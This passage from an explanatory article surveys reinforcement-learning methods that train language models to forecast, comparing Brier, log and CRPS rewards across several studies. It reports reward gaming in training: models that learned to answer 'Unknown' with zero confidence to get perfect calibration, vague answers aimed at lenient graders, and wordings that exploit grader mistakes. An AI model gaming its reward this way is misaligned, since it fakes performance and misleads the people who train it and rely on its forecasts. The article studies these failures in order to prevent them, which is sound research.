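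The Brier score is more stable, but it barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. Forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds an average penalty of 0.00008, about a thirtieth of the penalty for forecasting 25% when the true probability is 20%. Under the log score, the first error is penalized twice as much as the second. The Brier score seems the easier choice for training unless small probabilities matter.

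### Training a model to search

In most of these experiments, the model received a fixed set of articles and learned only to turn them into a probability. In three studies, the model searched for evidence itself during training, so that rewards based on the outcome also reinforced good research.

During training, the 35-billion-parameter model in *Do Your Own Research* reduced its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout, while its accuracy rose and its calibration error fell by 31%.

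Ye and colleagues measured how much of their model's improvement came from better research and how much from better judgement. They collected the articles that the model found before and after training, then gave both sets to several models that couldn't search. The articles found after training improved each model's Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. Training on yes/no and multiple-choice outcomes therefore improved the model's use of evidence several times as much as its research.

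They also had the model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. This lowered the Brier score from 0.668 with one date per event to 0.626, and helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The extra dates show the model how the right forecast changes as news arrives, though they don't provide independent outcomes.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on events that haven't happened yet. Each evening, the system takes 500 questions about the next day from 72 websites. The model has to search the web at least once and then give a probability. The system stores each rollout, looks up the answer the following evening, assigns the negative Brier score as the reward and updates the model. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters trained this way for eight days. Their accuracy, Brier scores and calibration on a fixed set of 500 questions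 generally improved from day to day.

Live training prevents outcomes from leaking to the model, but it creates other problems. On average, the system discarded 35.65% of questions because it couldn't find an answer in time. Some of these questions were about events that had been postponed or cancelled, so the discarded questions may have been more likely than the rest to end in "no". The models could also find prediction-market prices in their searches, so some of the improvement may come from learning to look up what other forecasters think. Han and colleagues leave that question open.

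### A full distribution paid on a yes/no outcome

Mantic's model was trained on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" For each question, the model describes several scenarios that could lead to the event, gives each a weight and a distribution over time, and combines them into a predictive distribution for when the event will happen. A program then uses this distribution to calculate the probability that the event happens before the deadline. The reward is based on the Brier score of that probability alone, not on the rest of the distribution.

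As with any yes/no target, the rest of the curve doesn't affect the reward. If the model gives an event a 30% chance of happening within 60 days, it gets the same reward whether it puts the whole 30% in the first week or the last. Mantic tested only the yes/no forecasts, so its results don't show whether the distributions were accurate.

Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from 65% to 69%. Mantic also trained a version without the prepared research or the tools for building distributions. That version gained only 3 points and never reached the other model's starting score of 38.6. Describing a distribution may help a model reason about a yes/no question, but Mantic removed the research and the tools together,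 so the experiment can't separate their effects.

FutureWorld provides limited evidence on whether yes/no training improves forecasts on other types of question. Han and colleagues tested their three trained models for five days on at most 50 questions a day, of which up to 20 were numerical and the rest multiple-choice. All three models scored better overall than before training, but the overall score combines both question types, so the improvement could have come entirely from the multiple-choice questions.

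None of these studies trains the same model on both a yes/no outcome and the number behind it. In theory, the number should be more informative. Suppose a model's only error is that its bell curve for inflation is centred slightly too high. A trainer who knows only whether inflation exceeded the median needs about 1.6 times as many outcomes to detect the error as one who knows the inflation figures. With a threshold that inflation exceeds 20% of the time, the trainer needs twice as many, and with one that it exceeds 2% of the time, about eight times as many. In practice, the unbounded errors and differing scales of numerical questions could offset some of this advantage. Mantic was training models on numerical questions by March 2026, and its November 2026 agent belongs with the experiments on numbers and distributions.

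## Training experiments in which the model names its own answer

Many forecasting questions ask who or what rather than whether something will happen, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The model gives an answer and its confidence, the probability that the answer is right. The trainer then scores whether the answer was right, which is a yes/no outcome. But the model's choice of answer determines which event is scored, and some rewards encourage it to choose an answer that is certain to be wrong.

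### Why a wrong answer can pay

Suppose an answer has a probability q of being right, and the model reports q honestly as its confidence. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the expected reward is

−[q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q²] = −q(1 − q).

This is −0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being right and 0 for an answer that is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model that answers "Unknown" with zero confidence therefore gets the best possible reward without forecasting anything.

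Adding one point for a right answer changes the expected reward to q − q(1 − q) = q², so the likeliest answer pays the most. With the log score, one point isn't enough. The expected reward is then

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is negative whenever q is between 0 and about 0.65. "Unknown" earns 0, so it beats every answer that is less than 65% likely.

The table shows the expected rewards if a trainer asks the model in the inflation example to name next month's rate. Higher is better.

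| Answer | Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| 3% | 0.35 | −0.23 | 0.12 | −0.30 |
| 6% | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the model has chosen an answer, all three rewards give it the highest expected reward for reporting its true confidence. They differ only in which answer they favour. The Brier reward alone gives a higher expected reward for answering 6% than 2%, because the model can be more certain that 6% is wrong.

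### How large the bonus has to be

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, consider any reward that gives a fixed bonus for a right answer and subtracts a proper penalty on the stated confidence. They prove that a likelier answer never earns a lower expected reward if, at every confidence level, the penalty when the answer is right exceeds the penalty when it is wrong by no more than the bonus.

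For the Brier score, this excess is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus is enough at every confidence. Under the log score, a model that states a confidence of 1% loses 4.6 points if its answer is right and only 0.01 if it is wrong, which gives it a strong incentive to answer wrongly.

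Limiting the model's confidence solves the problem. If confidence must stay between 0.001 and 0.999, as in the scoring-rule comparison by Turtel and colleagues, a bonus of ln 999 (about 6.9 points) is enough.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes all the safe rewards, including those whose bonus depends on the confidence. It starts from a quiz proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering beats abstaining on average only if the chance of being right is above t. Apart from fixed amounts that don't depend on the confidence, every safe reward is a weighted sum of the scores from such quizzes with different values of t. The model answers in each quiz whose t is below its stated confidence and abstains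 in the rest. Correctness plus Brier gives each quiz a weight of 2(1 − t). An answer that is more likely to be right does at least as well on average in every quiz, and therefore in the sum.

### Models that learned to give up

Damani and colleagues tested the Brier score as the only reward on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from two paragraphs. They started from a model that answered 63% of the questions correctly. Further training on the Brier score reduced its accuracy to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect.

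One experiment tested a reward of correctness plus a log score on a guessing game with five options of unknown probability. The model was given up to five past draws and asked to predict the next, but the prompt allowed it to abstain by answering −1 with zero confidence. It soon abstained on nearly every question. A model trained with correctness plus a Brier score kept guessing, with an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 0.02.

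On HotpotQA, however, the correctness-plus-log reward caused no collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for correctness plus Brier. The model may have avoided collapse because the HotpotQA prompt didn't offer a way to abstain, and training can reinforce only behavior that appears in some rollouts.

Tan and colleagues did observe models giving up on ordinary questions. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some source texts. If the model's chance of being right is below the value in the second column, an answer that is certain to be wrong gets a higher reward on average.

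| Reward | Giving up pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + twice the Brier score | 0.50 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ranking and the pattern across difficulty levels both match the theory. With twice the Brier score, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. Late in training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

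The theory is less good at predicting how much accuracy a model will lose. On DeepMath, a set of maths problems that the model could solve about 40–50% of the time, both of the partly unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the hard problems in another maths set, BigMath, twice the Brier score barely reduced accuracy (from 32.3% to 31.9%), although giving up would have earned the model more reward on most of them. A reward that causes no collapse on one data set may therefore still cause one on another.

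*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) calls this behaviour the "calibrated but wrong" shortcut. Its reward includes a bonus for correctly answering a question that the original model always got wrong. A reward that combines correctness with a Brier term removes the incentive to take the shortcut more simply.

### Accuracy and calibration with correctness plus Brier

Damani and colleagues trained models with a reward that adds a Brier term to correctness, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. In each rollout, the model reasoned about the question, answered it, analysed what could be wrong with the answer and stated its confidence. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.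 A second set of runs used 15,000 maths problems.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

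The extra reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and greatly improved calibration. Some of this improvement is easy to get, because a model that is right 62.1% of the time would have a calibration error of zero if it always stated a confidence of 0.621. Its Brier score would then be 0.235. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, so its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not very well.

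The separate confidence model, which is as large as the main one, was as well calibrated as RLCR on maths and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR did better on six other data sets that neither model had trained on, with an average calibration error of 0.21 against the confidence model's 0.24. Training on correctness alone gave 0.46, worse than the untrained model's 0.40.

Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to a single quiz with t = 0.5. This reward only teaches a model whether its confidence is above 0.5. The calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times RLCR's.

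In theory, rewards for correctness and calibration could conflict. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when a model is overconfident, the update that most improves accuracy worsens calibration. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so making them more common also raises average confidence. One way to separate the two rewards is to apply the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence, so that the model can't gain by changing its answer. Damani and colleagues got 62.0% accuracy with this method, but a higher calibration error than with RLCR (0.08). The conflict was small in these experiments.

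A bigger limitation is that training can only reinforce confidence levels that the model tries. When Damani and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, its calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.23. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before training, Qwen3-8B stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and it stated high confidence in its wrong answers too. Training with RLCR lowered the calibration error, but the model got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder of two maths tests than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

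Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each confidence level is proportional to how often the model states that level. A model that nearly always says 0.9 therefore learns very slowly that 0.3 would sometimes be better. To fix this, they first fine-tune the model on examples spread evenly across confidence levels. This improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers with all five training methods they tested.

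RLCR also leaves much of the model's belief unscored. In the inflation example, the best report is "2%, confidence 0.45", and it would stay the same if the model moved its probability of 0.20 from 6% inflation to 10%. A user can sample several answers to the same question and collect their confidences, but these may be inconsistent with each other. Damani and colleagues found that the confidences for different answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA and to more than 1 on unfamiliar data sets.

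### OpenForecaster and questions made from news

All these questions already had answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of reward to forecasting in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They built a training set called OpenForesight and used it to train OpenForecaster, a version of Qwen3-8B.

The training questions came from about 248,000 news articles dated June 2023 to April 2025. One language model wrote three questions per article, and another checked them, chose the best one for each article and removed clues to the answer. More than 40% of the chosen questions had contained the answer itself, for example in the background text. After filtering, 52,183 questions remained, or 7% of the original 745,000. Nearly two-thirds of the answers were names of people or places, and numerical answers were excluded. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions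 made the model worse at forecasting.

The team compared three rewards, whose names can be confusing. Its "Brier score" is the whole RLCR reward, which averages q². "Accuracy + Brier" therefore rewards a right answer twice and averages q + q².

- Accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that it scored worse on the RLCR measure than always answering "Unknown".
- The RLCR reward improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.
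- With the second bonus, this share fell to about 4%. Accuracy was higher, and the RLCR score was equally good.

The 40% is surprising because, under the RLCR reward, any honest guess scores higher on average than "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues explain that the advantage is tiny on hard questions, so the reward does little to encourage the model to explore possible answers. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average.

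Overconfidence probably contributed too. If the model states a confidence c in an answer whose true chance is q, its expected RLCR reward is 2qc − c², which is negative when c is more than twice q. A model that states 0.30 for an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.03, so it would do better to answer "Unknown" until it lowers its confidence. The second bonus raises that expected reward to +0.07. Before training, the model's average reward on the validation questions was −0.009, slightly worse than if it had answered "Unknown" every time. Withholding a guess for this reason is hedging, and it happened even though the reward should prevent it in a well-calibrated model.

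The final model also trained on 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. The team tested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets not used in training. OpenForecaster answered 33% correctly. It beat GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size, on the RLCR measure. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B, but less accurate than several other large models. With so few questions, the standard error of its accuracy is about 2.7 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

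Some of the improvement came from lower confidence in wrong answers. For example, the team asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025. The correct answer was India. The model was wrong before training and at two points during training, but its confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.60 and then to 0.30.

### Are named answers a less noisy reward?

Chandak and colleagues prefer to have the model name its own answer, partly because they consider yes/no rewards too noisy. Wrong reasoning has about a 50% chance of leading to the correct answer on a yes/no question, and training then reinforces that reasoning. Wrong reasoning is much less likely to lead to the correct answer when the model has to name it.

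The argument holds for right answers but not for wrong ones. Suppose good reasoning leads to the right answer on a yes/no question 70% of the time and bad reasoning 50%. A right answer is then 1.4 times as likely after good reasoning as after bad. If the model has to give a name, and good reasoning leads to the right one 40% of the time and bad reasoning 5%, the ratio is 8. But wrong answers are about equally informative about the quality of the reasoning in both cases, and they are more common with names. The model also has to find the right name in at least one rollout before training can reinforce it.

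The team's comparison of training data gives only limited support to the idea that less noise in the training questions produces better forecasters. It trained the same model on 20,000 yes/no questions, on 20,000 questions with named answers, or on 10,000 of each. On the validation questions, which ask for names, the average RLCR score rose from −0.009 to 0.004 with yes/no questions, 0.086 with named answers and 0.065 with the mix. But training on named answers alone didn't improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, while the other two data sets did. If less noise were enough to make the model a better forecaster, training on named answers should have helped there too. The model seems to have learned skills specific to each kind of question. The yes/no questions also came from a prediction market and the named-answer questions from *Forbes* articles, so noise isn't the only difference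 between them.

### Vague answers and mistaken graders

A model that chooses its own answer can also raise its reward by making the answer vaguer. If it names one person as Ukraine's next prime minister and correctly reports a 0.40 probability of being right, its RLCR reward is 0.16 on average. "A current minister" might have a 0.90 probability of being right, which would earn 0.81 on average if the grader accepted it. A model that predicts a range has the same incentive to make it so wide that it can't miss. A trainer can counter that by subtracting the range's width from the reward, but a phrase has no width to measure.

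OpenForesight relies on rules instead. Each question specifies the form of the answer, such as a person's full name, the correct answers are usually one to three words long, and the grader's instructions require a strict match. Chandak and colleagues don't report how often the model gave vague answers or how often the grader accepted them.

The grader is a language model. It has to accept "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" for "Geoffrey Hinton" and reject other names. Comparing an answer with the correct one is easier than judging it without knowing the correct one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, showed this for maths problems. When given the correct answer, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).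 DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 with the correct answer but only 0.72 without it.

For OpenForecaster, Qwen3-4B graded the answers during training and Llama-4-Scout graded them in the tests. Their grades matched on about 97% of answers. The team also read answers to 207 questions and agreed with the grading in more than 95% of cases.

Even random grading errors distort the confidence that a model learns. If the grader misjudges 5% of answers, right and wrong alike, an answer with a 10% chance of being right counts as right

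0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%

of the time. The best confidence to report is then 0.14. Tests with the same grader would show good calibration, because they would contain the same errors.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to cause them. A grader that reads the model's answer can make mistakes that depend on the wording, and training will reinforce any wording the grader wrongly accepts. The resolver in *Future-as-Label* avoided this problem because it never saw the forecasts. OpenForecaster probably didn't learn to cause such errors on a large scale, since the team's hand-checked answers included some from the trained model and a different grader scored the final test. However, the two graders could share some weaknesses.

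Damani and colleagues avoided the problem in training by using exact text matching for HotpotQA and keeping only maths problems with numerical answers. Exact matching doesn't give credit for a vague phrase, but it also marks a correct name wrong if the model adds a middle name. The model then learns to state too little confidence in correct answers.

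## Training experiments with numbers and full distributions

When a model forecasts a number, a program measures the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so no grader has to decide whether they match. The trainer still has to choose whether to reward each guess for being close or to reward the distribution the guesses form together.

Park and colleagues made the closest direct comparison of these two rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B with each reward to predict numbers from text: how long a GPU program takes to run, how much memory a Python program uses, and three chemical properties of molecules. None of these is a future event, and each input has one recorded answer. The model is uncertain only because it can't run the program or test the molecule.

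### Credit for a set of guesses

For each input, the model wrote 12 rollouts, each a number with no reasoning. One version of the training rewarded each rollout with its own negative squared error. The other treated the 12 numbers as random draws from a predictive distribution and scored them together with the CRPS. The CRPS is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws.

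If group-relative training gave every rollout the same score for the whole set, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Park and colleagues therefore use leave-one-out credit, which rewards each rollout by the amount the set's CRPS would get worse without it.

Suppose the outcome is 5 and the model guesses 3, 4 and 8. The guesses are 2, 1 and 3 away from the outcome, an average of 2. The average distance between two guesses is 20/9, counting all nine ordered pairs, including each guess with itself. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, or 2 − 10/9 ≈ 0.889.

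| Guess | CRPS without it (lower is better) | Credit | Squared-error reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.111 | −4 |
| 4 | 1.250 | 0.361 | −1 |
| 8 | 1.250 | 0.361 | −9 |

Under squared error, 8 scores worst, so training makes such guesses rarer. Under the CRPS, 8 earns as much credit as 4, because without 8 both remaining guesses would be too low. The guess of 3 earns the least because 4 is on the same side of the outcome and closer to it. After the trainer subtracts the average credit, 3 has a negative advantage (−0.167) and the other two each have a positive one (+0.083).

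A guess of 20 instead of 8 would have earned a credit of −0.972, so the credit doesn't reward a guess merely for being different.

### Why the CRPS reward improved accuracy

In the tests, each forecast was the average of 32 samples from the model. Park and colleagues also compared both rewards with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct number as text. For the two program tasks, the table gives the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes, where 1 is a perfect ordering. For the molecules, it gives the root-mean-square error.

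| Task | Fine-tuning | Squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU run time (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Python memory (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Solubility (lower is better) | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| Hydration energy (lower is better) | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity (lower is better) | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |

The CRPS reward did best on all five tasks, and its lead was statistically significant on all but solubility. This is surprising for the molecular tasks, which were scored by root-mean-square error, because a squared-error reward should minimize that measure.

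Park and colleagues' explanation is that guesses on both sides of the outcome partly cancel when averaged. During training on GPU run times, the guesses fell on both sides for 53.6% of inputs with the CRPS reward and 37.7% with squared error. The CRPS also keeps the rollouts different from each other, which group-relative training needs in order to learn. Both explanations concern how the model learns, because when only one outcome is possible, the CRPS and squared error both give their best score to predicting that outcome with certainty.

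More variety among the guesses may account for part of the gain. Adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward lowered the error on hydration energy to 2.388, a reduction 86% as large as the one from the CRPS. But the bonus didn't help with GPU run times. Leave-one-out credit seems to matter there, since a CRPS reward without it reached a rank correlation of only 0.62.

These models are not the best way to predict molecular properties. Uni-Mol, a specialized model that uses the molecules' three-dimensional structure, has an error of 1.480 on hydration energy.

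### Useful spread that is still too narrow

As theory predicts, the model trained on squared error learned to give almost the same number in every rollout. On the memory task, its forecasts for the same program had a standard deviation of 0.002 bytes, but its average error was about 29,800 bytes.

Park and colleagues tested calibration by rescaling the spread of each model's guesses after training and checking how often the 90% ranges contained the outcome. Averaged over the five tasks, this share differed from 90% by 3 percentage points with the CRPS reward, 15 with fine-tuning and 42 with squared error. The spread of the CRPS-trained model's guesses was also the best predictor of which inputs it would get wrong.

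The rescaling hides how narrow the original distributions were. If a model is well calibrated, the standard deviation of its guesses should be about as large as its typical error. On hydration energy, the CRPS-trained model's guesses had a standard deviation of 0.31, and its error was nearly eight times as large, at 2.36. The ratio was about six for lipophilicity and more than three for solubility. Without the rescaling, these forecasts would be badly overconfident.

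One likely cause is that researchers split the molecules into training and test sets by core structure, so the test molecules differ from those the model was trained on. The spread of the model's predictions may have suited familiar molecules but not new ones. A model trained on past events faces a similar problem if the world changes.

For GPU run times, the CRPS-trained model scored worse than the fine-tuned model even on the CRPS itself, 0.339 to 0.307 (lower is better). Its predictions were closer on most programs but too narrow on a few hard ones. Without the hardest 2%, it scored slightly better than the fine-tuned model.

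### Plain and fair versions of the sample CRPS

The formula that Park and colleagues use slightly favours distributions that are too narrow. It estimates a distribution's spread from K draws by averaging the distance over all K² ordered pairs, including the K pairs that match a draw with itself and so have a distance of zero. The estimate is therefore, on average, (K − 1)/K of the true spread. Since spread lowers the penalty, the formula rewards it too little.

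If the trainer uses the plain formula to score sets of K independent draws, the model does best by cutting off the lowest and highest 1/(2K) of its probability and scaling up the rest. In the inflation example, sets of four draws change the best probabilities for 2%, 3% and 6% inflation from 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 to 0.43, 0.47 and 0.10, so the formula rewards the model for halving the probability of 6% inflation.

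With 12 draws, the probability of 6% inflation falls only to 0.17. For a continuous quantity, ranges meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time would contain it about 82% of the time, and a bell curve's standard deviation would shrink by about a fifth. This narrowing is too small to explain the narrow distributions on the molecule tasks, but it is worth avoiding.

The correction, known as the fair CRPS, leaves out the pairs of a draw with itself:

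average distance to the outcome − (sum of distances over all ordered pairs) / (2K(K − 1)).

On average, the fair CRPS equals the CRPS of the distribution that produced the draws, however many there are, so the honest distribution again scores best. With the guesses 3, 4 and 8, the fair CRPS is 2 − 20/12 = 0.333. The leave-one-out credits become −0.333 for 3, −0.333 for 4 and +0.667 for 8.

The guess of 4 loses credit even though it was the closest, because the other two guesses, 3 and 8, score perfectly without it. Any two guesses on opposite sides of the outcome have a fair CRPS of exactly zero, however far apart they are. Similarly, if two of three guesses are exactly right, the third can be anything without affecting the score. These effects average out over many draws and outcomes, but they make the reward noisier when groups are small.

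If a model submits 12 specific values as its forecast, the plain formula gives the exact CRPS, because those values are the whole distribution. If the 12 values are samples from a model that could have produced others, the fair version is the right one.

Using more rollouts also reduces the bias. Park and colleagues tried 4, 8, 12 and 24 rollouts with the plain formula, and the rank correlations for GPU run times were 0.59, 0.65, 0.66 and 0.66, respectively. Computing the CRPS reward took only 0.04% of the time for a training step.

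Park and colleagues also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which let them use the same settings for milliseconds and bytes. This division is less risky when each input has one fixed answer, but a trainer who applies the method to future events should leave it out.

### Correct bins with a Brier or CRPS term

A model can also report a distribution directly by assigning probabilities to ranges of values. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this format to speed up the search for faster GPU programs. Such a search may generate thousands of candidates, and compiling, checking and timing each one takes from about 20 seconds to several minutes. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B to forecast how fast a candidate would run compared with a reference program, so that the search could time only the promising ones.

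The model gives a probability for each of eight ordered bins, running from much slower than the reference to more than four times as fast. The team compared three rewards:

- one point if the most likely bin is correct
- the same point plus 1 minus the Brier score over all eight bins
- the same point plus 1 minus the CRPS over the eight bins

An honest forecast is optimal under all three, but the reward for the correct bin alone ignores how the model divides the remaining probability.

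The test set had 480 programs. "Speedup recovered" is the speed of the fastest program found by timing only the model's top-ranked candidates, as a percentage of the speed of the fastest program available. It is averaged over several limits on how many candidates can be timed. The forecast error is the distance between the measured speedup and a typical value for the most likely bin. The table shows changes from the untrained model.

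| Reward | Speedup recovered (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Forecast error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 82.9% | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Correct bin | −1.3 points | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correct bin + CRPS | −1.1 points | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correct bin + Brier | +2.1 points | −0.106 | +0.130 |

The Brier term clearly improved calibration, although an error of 0.335 is still high. The differences in recovered speedup are less convincing, because the untrained model's result had a standard deviation of 3.85 points over three repeats.

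Training on the correct bin alone made confidence a worse guide to forecast error. Khan and colleagues measured this with an index that is 0 if the error always falls as confidence rises and 1 if it always rises. The index was 0.22 before training, 0.52 after training on the correct bin alone and 0.05 after training with the Brier term.

Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS to help more than the Brier score, because it gives partial credit for being a few bins away. The opposite happened, probably because the CRPS penalty was too small. If the model gives the correct bin a probability p and the bin next to it the rest, the Brier penalty is (1 − p)², while the CRPS penalty is (1 − p)²/7, because the team divided the CRPS by the seven boundaries between bins. Relative to the one point for a correct bin, the CRPS term was therefore only a seventh as strong as the Brier term for near misses,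 where an ordered score should be most useful. Multiplying the CRPS term by seven would have made the test fairer. Without that change, the experiment doesn't show that ignoring the order of the bins is better.

The absolute error of the forecasts increased with all three rewards. This may be partly because the reward for a correct bin favours the most likely bin, while absolute error favours the median.

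The team used the Brier-trained model in a real search that generated four times as many candidates as an ordinary search and timed only the quarter that the model ranked highest, so both searches timed the same number. The model-guided search found a faster program on three of six tasks and a program of about equal speed on a fourth. The ordinary search did better on the other two, by 5% and 7%.

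### Several options on real future events

Programs and molecules provide thousands of examples with immediate answers. Future events are harder to learn from because their outcomes depend partly on chance, and the answers to many questions can depend on the same unexpected event.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, of which 645 had more than two outcomes. The model forecast each event on about four dates, each time giving a probability for every option. The main runs used the negative Brier score as the reward. Only the experiments on dividing by the standard deviation used a log score, with a floor of 0.001. That floor can distort forecasts more with many options than with two, because a model can gain by giving several unlikely options zero probability at once.

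The 230 test events, from March to May 2026, had an average of eight options. Training raised the share of events for which the model's top option was correct from 41.6% to 50.5%. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, about the same as the 0.624 of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger general-purpose model. Spreading probability evenly across the options would have scored 0.771. The trained model was still well behind the market, giving the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the market did, on a geometric average, compared with about half before training.

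The forecasts on different dates didn't have to build on each other. Ye and colleagues also trained a version that kept a notebook from one date to the next, and its Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.630. They suggest this is because the reward for each date didn't credit the model for notes that helped it later.

They also trained the same base model with OpenForecaster's method, which asks the model for one answer and a confidence. To score it on the same test, they assigned the stated confidence to the option the model named and split the remaining probability evenly among the others. The top option was correct 42.8% of the time, slightly more often than before training, but the Brier score worsened to 0.765.

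Dividing the remaining probability evenly among the unnamed options can worsen the Brier score. Suppose a model gives two of eight options a probability of 0.40 each and splits the other 0.20 evenly among the remaining six. Its expected Brier score is 0.67 if it reports the full distribution. If it can only name one of the two favourites with a confidence of 0.40, and the other 0.60 is divided evenly among the remaining seven options, the expected score is 0.79.

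However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target, because the two versions also trained differently. The OpenForecaster version learned from questions generated from news articles, with a fixed set of passages to read, while the other version learned to search. In the test, the OpenForecaster version used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. On a second benchmark, FutureX, it did improve the Brier score, from 0.612 to 0.583, though less than Ye and colleagues' own method (0.528).

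Some options are ranges of a number, and the model is instructed to estimate a distribution for the number and calculate each option's probability from it. The Brier score penalizes probability on a wrong range equally whether that range is near the correct one or far from it, while a CRPS over the ordered ranges would penalize it less when the range is near.

### An agent trained on numerical questions

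*Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes Mantic's experiment, the largest of these on future events. Mantic's March 2026 model made yes/no forecasts from research by other agents. The new agent does its own research, runs code and submits a probability distribution. Most of its training questions have numerical answers.

Untrained models have not been very good at stating such distributions. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked several models to estimate statistics such as the average weight of US adults with a particular combination of medical conditions, and compared their answers with estimates based on five randomly chosen people. On the health questions, the central estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer than the five-person estimate 74% of the time, but its average CRPS was 17% worse. A few large misses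 or distributions that were too narrow could explain the difference. The models tested are now old, but the result shows that good single numbers don't guarantee good distributions.

Mantic's first problem was a shortage of questions. About 848,000 numerical questions resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026, but only about 3,900 remained after the team removed duplicates, sports, weather, cryptocurrency prices and low-quality questions. Mantic therefore used language models to generate 45,000 questions from the news. One was how many vessels would remain in the Persian Gulf, according to the latest figure reported by Japan's Foreign Ministry as of June 30, 2026.

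The agent's starting model, Inkling 2 Small, has a knowledge cutoff of September 15, 2026, so its training text may have contained the answers to questions like that one. The test avoids this problem because all of its forecasts were for dates after the cutoff.

On 200 numerical test questions, the trained agent was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. Because the log score varies so much, small differences in accuracy on 200 questions could be due to chance. Improvements on generated questions carried over to questions from public forecasting sites.

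The lower cost let Mantic make 100,000 forecasts of revenue and earnings for companies in the S&P 500. The forecasts cover 50 scenarios and come in pairs, one assuming the scenario happens and the other assuming it doesn't. Only one forecast in each pair can be scored, so outcomes alone can't show how accurately the agent predicts a scenario's effect.

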